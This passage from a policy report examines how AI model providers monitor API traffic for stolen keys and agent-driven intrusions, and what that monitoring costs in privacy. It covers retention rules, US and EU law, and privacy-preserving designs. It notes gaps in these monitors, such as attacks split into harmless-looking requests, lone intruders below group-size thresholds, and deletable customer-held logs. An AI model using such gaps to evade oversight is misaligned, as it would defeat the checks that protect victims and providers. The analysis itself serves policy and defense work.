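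A general duty would need to be looser, since a chatbot company can't check the passport of every casual user. It could require resellers to hold working contact details and a stable identifier for every user, and to verify the identity of those who run agents in large volumes. A small application company might still find this expensive and hand the work to a large gateway, which would concentrate the market.

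The shell-company experiment suggests that sending resellers a copy of the rules would achieve little. Providers could instead copy the researchers' method and have test customers apply for access under suspicious circumstances. A reseller that repeatedly asked no questions could lose its discount or its contract. This threat would not work on a service like Jet Night, which appears to depend on stolen keys and has no contract to lose. The provider can only find those keys and disable them.

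## What monitoring costs in privacy, and ways to reduce the cost

To find the few stolen keys and intrusions, a provider has to examine everyone else's work too. In the earlier example of a million accounts, it checked 999,950 lawful accounts a day to look for 50 intrusions. Most of those customers would never notice, but their conversations may contain things that they, or the people they deal with, have good reason to keep private.

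### What lawful customers expose

An agent sends its provider whatever it reads. A programmer's agent sends source code and any passwords left in the files. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions privileged legal material and drug-safety reports as documents that only certain people may see. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds financial records, health data and unpublished research. Agents also tend to expose more than chatbots because they open files and systems themselves. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) contrasts a model that processes one customer-service transcript with an agent that can move through a company's systems.

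Much of the material in a provider's logs concerns people who never dealt with the provider. A patient whose hospital summarises records with a hosted model probably doesn't know which company runs it. Victims of an intrusion probably don't know either. If an agent copies a retailer's database through the model, the logs will contain the customer records too, so keeping them as evidence creates another copy of the stolen data.

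Monitoring can intrude on these people in four ways, which the table lists from least to most serious. The table uses the same example, with both stages of detection working independently.

| Intrusion | What happens | Lawful accounts affected | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scanning | Software scores the conversation | 999,950 a day | Blocked work; avoidance of lawful subjects |
| Storage | The provider keeps a copy | Up to 999,950 | Theft, court orders, new uses of the data |
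| Human reading | An employee reads it | About 20 a day | A stranger learns a secret |
| Disclosure to the state | An authority receives it | Few, if staff confirm each case first | Investigation or arrest |

Storing records creates a privacy risk even if nobody at the provider reads them. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted evidence for a copyright lawsuit. OpenAI later had to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The preservation order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

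Human reading affects far fewer people, but at 20 lawful accounts a day, reviewers would read about 7,300 a year, and one account may contain the records of thousands of patients or clients.

### How long providers keep conversations

The main providers keep most business conversations for a month or two, unless the customer has a special agreement. The table shows their rules in 2026.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations | Zero retention |
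|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to protect OpenAI's services or other people | Approved customers |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to enforce its usage policy | By agreement |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation | Temporary exception for some Fable customers |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Staff may read them | No option in the monitoring policy |
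| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | No routine abuse log | Up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement are exempt from abuse logs by default |
| Amazon Bedrock, Fable 5 and 5.1 | Up to 30 days | AWS staff may read them | Eligible customers until 31 December 2026 |

The 55-day rule comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and Google sets separate rules for its cloud platform. Microsoft staff also examine prompts and replies for signs of misuse, though some business customers can apply to change this. Microsoft warns that without human review, abuse detection "may be less accurate".

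Some data remains even under zero retention. OpenAI may cache encrypted data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours, and it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Google still records token counts and response times for OpenAI models on its cloud, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. These records can help reveal that a key was stolen, but not what the thief did with it.

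### The dispute over the strongest models

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days, even for customers who had zero retention for its other models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns can be seen only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

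Willing reports that many customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves.

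Anthropic's *Covered Models* still applies the retention requirement by default, including to Fable 5.2, released in November, although some coverage said the requirement had ended. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without retention for their own internal applications. The exception doesn't cover Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models. Under one arrangement, called Safety Retention, it may store and read conversations that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn an operator who owns the account.

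### What an investigator loses

The ShinyHunters affiliates used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. Suppose a provider discovers a similar theft on day 21.

| Question | With 30 days of conversations | With zero retention |
|---|---|---|
| When did the unfamiliar use begin? | Account records can show this | Account records can show this |
| Which organisations did the agent attack? | The provider can list most of them | Only those named in sessions still running |
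| What did it steal, and where are the backdoors? | Tool results contain much of the answer | Mostly unknown |
| Did the operator use other keys? | Compare text, addresses and times | Compare addresses and times |
| Would a better classifier have caught it earlier? | Run it on the stored conversations | No way to test |

Live checks still run under zero retention and may block some of the attack. But OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, so they can miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests.

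The investigator may recover a little of the history. If the harness resends the whole conversation with each request, as Codex does, a request on day 21 may reveal most of the earlier part of that session. The agent may also reload notes from older sessions. A provider that starts storing conversations once it confirms the theft could capture those notes, but it couldn't recover sessions that ended on day 4.

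Even 30 days of storage may be too short. If the provider discovers the three-week campaign on day 41, 20 days after it ended, the conversations from the first 11 days will be gone, probably including the first break-in. With 55 days of storage, the provider would still have all of them.

### When a duty to scan becomes a state search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. But if a company searches as the government's agent, the same limits apply, and a court may exclude evidence from a search that violates them. A badly designed legal duty to monitor could make a company the government's agent, which could make convictions harder to obtain.

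In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests for railway workers and authorised others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government action, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and strongly encouraged them. It still allowed the tests without warrants, to protect railway safety.

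Appeals courts have generally treated companies' voluntary searches for child abuse images as private rather than government searches. In *United States v. Richardson* (2010) and *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), the courts held that a legal duty to report such images did not make the email company AOL a government agent when it scanned for them, because the law did not require it to scan.

Courts have disagreed about what the authorities may open without a warrant. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email. NCMEC, the clearing house for such reports, opened the email and also three other attachments. The court held that NCMEC was a government body or agent and had searched further than AOL. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another court found that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no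 employee had viewed for that report. *United States v. Reddick* (2018) had reached the opposite result, reasoning that a file match left almost no doubt about the contents.

That reasoning would rarely help with intrusions, because an alert is far less certain than a file match. In the million-account example, a third of the alerts are false even after the second stage.

Supporters of a scanning duty can point out that American law requires banks to monitor their customers. The Supreme Court upheld the main reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, it held that customers had no constitutional privacy interest in ordinary bank records. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), an appeals court held that customers did have such an interest in their emails, even though the email company could read them. Prompts can be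 as revealing as emails, but they are addressed to the company's own system, like instructions to a bank. No appeals court appears to have decided whether to treat prompts like emails or like bank records.

Lawmakers could avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting what they require. They could have providers compare addresses, times and volumes with an owner's habits. This check uses business records, which usually have weaker constitutional protection than the contents of messages, and the owner can consent to it. Lawmakers could also require providers to report crimes they have already found, which would resemble the child-abuse rule that the courts have accepted. A law that made providers read every conversation and send the results to the police would be much easier to challenge.

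### European limits

Model providers must follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) whenever it applies to the personal data in their customers' conversations. The regulation requires a legal ground and a specific purpose for storing such data, and it limits both the data and the storage period to what is necessary for that purpose. It sets no maximum number of days. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements is therefore too strong as a general statement.

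A provider normally handles business conversations on the customer's instructions. If it uses them for its own investigations, it probably becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal ground, such as a legitimate interest in keeping its service secure. Health data has extra protection. Companies may process data about criminal offences only if EU or national law authorises it, so a shared private register of suspected hackers would be hard to justify.

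The Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties may not apply to model APIs, since their status under the Act is unsettled. A law requiring scanning would still have to respect the rights to privacy and data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The Court of Justice has used those rights to strike down broad storage duties. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it annulled a directive that made telecom companies keep everyone's connection records for six months to two years. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed general storage of such data only for a limited time and in response to a serious threat to national security, but it also allowed targeted storage to fight serious crime. Those records showed who contacted whom, but not what they said. A law that required model providers to keep every conversation would intrude further, so a duty limited to suspicious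 accounts would have a better chance of surviving in court.

### Five technical compromises

Engineers have proposed several ways to detect misuse while exposing less of each conversation.

| Design | What it protects | What an investigator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of groups | Individual conversations | Rare cases and exact evidence |
| Classifier scores only | The text | Victims' names, context and the chance to check a mistake |
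| Short storage, extended after a flag | Most customers' older records | Attacks discovered late |
| Scanning in sealed hardware | The text, from the provider's staff | Easy inspection and correction |
| Logs held by the customer | The text, from the provider's staff | Independent control of the evidence |

*Group summaries* work best for widespread misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a system in which a model writes a short description of each conversation without private details. Software groups similar descriptions, and the model summarises each group. The system discards groups that are too small, then checks the remaining summaries for details that could identify someone. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam. An intruder working alone could fall below the minimum group size and so never appear in a summary.

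Google uses a related method for a cyber version of Gemini 4 Argon, turning conversations into what it calls "anonymized shingles". In computing, a shingle is a short, overlapping piece of text. If software converts shingles into coded fingerprints, it can detect that two accounts sent nearly the same instructions without showing anyone the words. The fingerprints aren't perfectly private, because someone who knows the coding method can convert a guess at the text and look for a match.

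*Classifier scores* reveal less than conversations and take up very little space. An Anthropic policy from July 2024 set a retention period of seven years for these scores, compared with at most two years for flagged consumer prompts. A run of high scores can show that an account deserves attention, but the provider can't use them to identify a victim or find out whether a security test had permission. Old scores are still sensitive, because they can keep a lawful customer under suspicion for years, and the customer can't disprove them once the conversations are gone.

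*Short storage* with an extension for flagged conversations is close to current practice. Its weakness is that the provider deletes conversations that its classifier wrongly clears. The provider could reduce this loss by preserving an account's remaining records as soon as an owner or victim reports an attack, before anyone decides whether a crime took place.

*Sealed hardware* uses confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts data so that the rest of the machine can't read it. The processor also signs a description of the software it is running, a step called remote attestation. The customer's software checks the signed description before sending anything and can reject a server running unapproved code. An approved classifier could then scan a conversation and release only an alert.

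In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such systems could improve both safety and privacy, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Each new classifier changes the software that customers have approved, and staff can't easily examine a false alarm if they can't see the text. The strictest designs remove even more evidence. OpenPCC, an open standard described by the Cloud Security Alliance, stores nothing and makes customers anonymous. If a provider can't link two requests to the same customer, it can't compare an account's activity with its history or warn a key's owner.

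OpenAI and Anthropic are now introducing customer-held logs as a compromise. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, explains that OpenAI's system encrypts an exchange if a classifier flags it or a sampling rule selects it, then writes it to the customer's own storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index and a reference. Its staff receive an alert's category and severity but not the text of the exchange. Because the system doesn't store every exchange, it may not preserve a record of a whole campaign.

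Anthropic's version analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends alerts directly to the customer. This works well for a bank with a stolen key, because the bank has trained investigators and a strong reason to act. It would be useless if the agent's operator owned the account, because the alert and the evidence would go to the suspect. A thief with an administrator's login might also be able to delete the logs.

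The design also makes the customer responsible for the investigation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues that zero retention only shifts the forensic work. An organisation under attack would depend on the customer holding the key to share what it found. Providers could reasonably offer customer-held logs to established companies that agree to preserve evidence and answer urgent questions. For customers they know little about, they could keep short-term logs themselves.

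### Evidence of harm to lawful users

People who think someone is watching may avoid lawful activities. The best-known studies examined what people read and searched for online after Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in June 2013. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar fall in Google searches for terms that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the government. News events could have influenced both trends, although the researchers compared them with trends for less sensitive subjects.

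An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) gives more direct evidence of cause. She reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring their online activity, then asked whether they would discuss a political issue on Facebook. The reminder made participants less willing to speak if they considered such surveillance justified and thought they held a minority view.

All three studies concern personal activity and surveillance by the state. They don't show how much programmers would change their behaviour if a company scanned their requests to a coding agent. The effect could be larger for security work, where a lawful question can lead to a block or a ban, but nobody appears to have measured it. Microsoft's restriction on Fable 5 shows that organisations also limit their use of a model when they dislike the provider's storage rules.

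Breaches are easier to document. In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including conversations and secret keys. Neither case is known to have involved logs kept specifically for investigating abuse, but such logs would contain the same kinds of material.

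Identity checks give providers another set of sensitive data to protect. In 2025, attackers obtained about 13,000 selfies and identity documents from Tea, a dating-safety app, which said it had kept them to meet law-enforcement requirements. The same year, a breach at a contractor exposed identity photos of about 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. Customers can't replace their faces, and replacing a passport takes much longer than replacing a stolen API key, which takes minutes.

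### Is business traffic less private?

Defenders of monitoring argue that business API traffic deserves less protection than personal chats. Companies already watch their own systems for dishonest employees, and Anthropic reports that its customers want help extending this monitoring to agents. A business can also negotiate a contract, compare providers and warn its staff. Much of the traffic is code, logs and automated tasks, which reveal less about a person's thoughts than a private conversation with a chatbot.

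This is a good argument for scanning a company's coding agents, particularly for signs of key theft, because the company benefits from that scanning. It is a weaker argument for storing records or having people read them. A law firm may have agreed to the provider's terms, but its clients haven't, and the firm's duty of confidentiality exists for their benefit. An employer's right to inspect its own systems also doesn't automatically extend to a model provider.

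The label "business" can also be misleading. A company that offers a mental-health chatbot may send every conversation through a commercial API, so the provider receives intimate messages under a business contract, while a consumer subscription may be used only for hobby coding. Retention rules based on how sensitive the material is would protect people better than rules based only on account type, but the provider would have to rely on the customer to describe the material honestly or scan it to find out.
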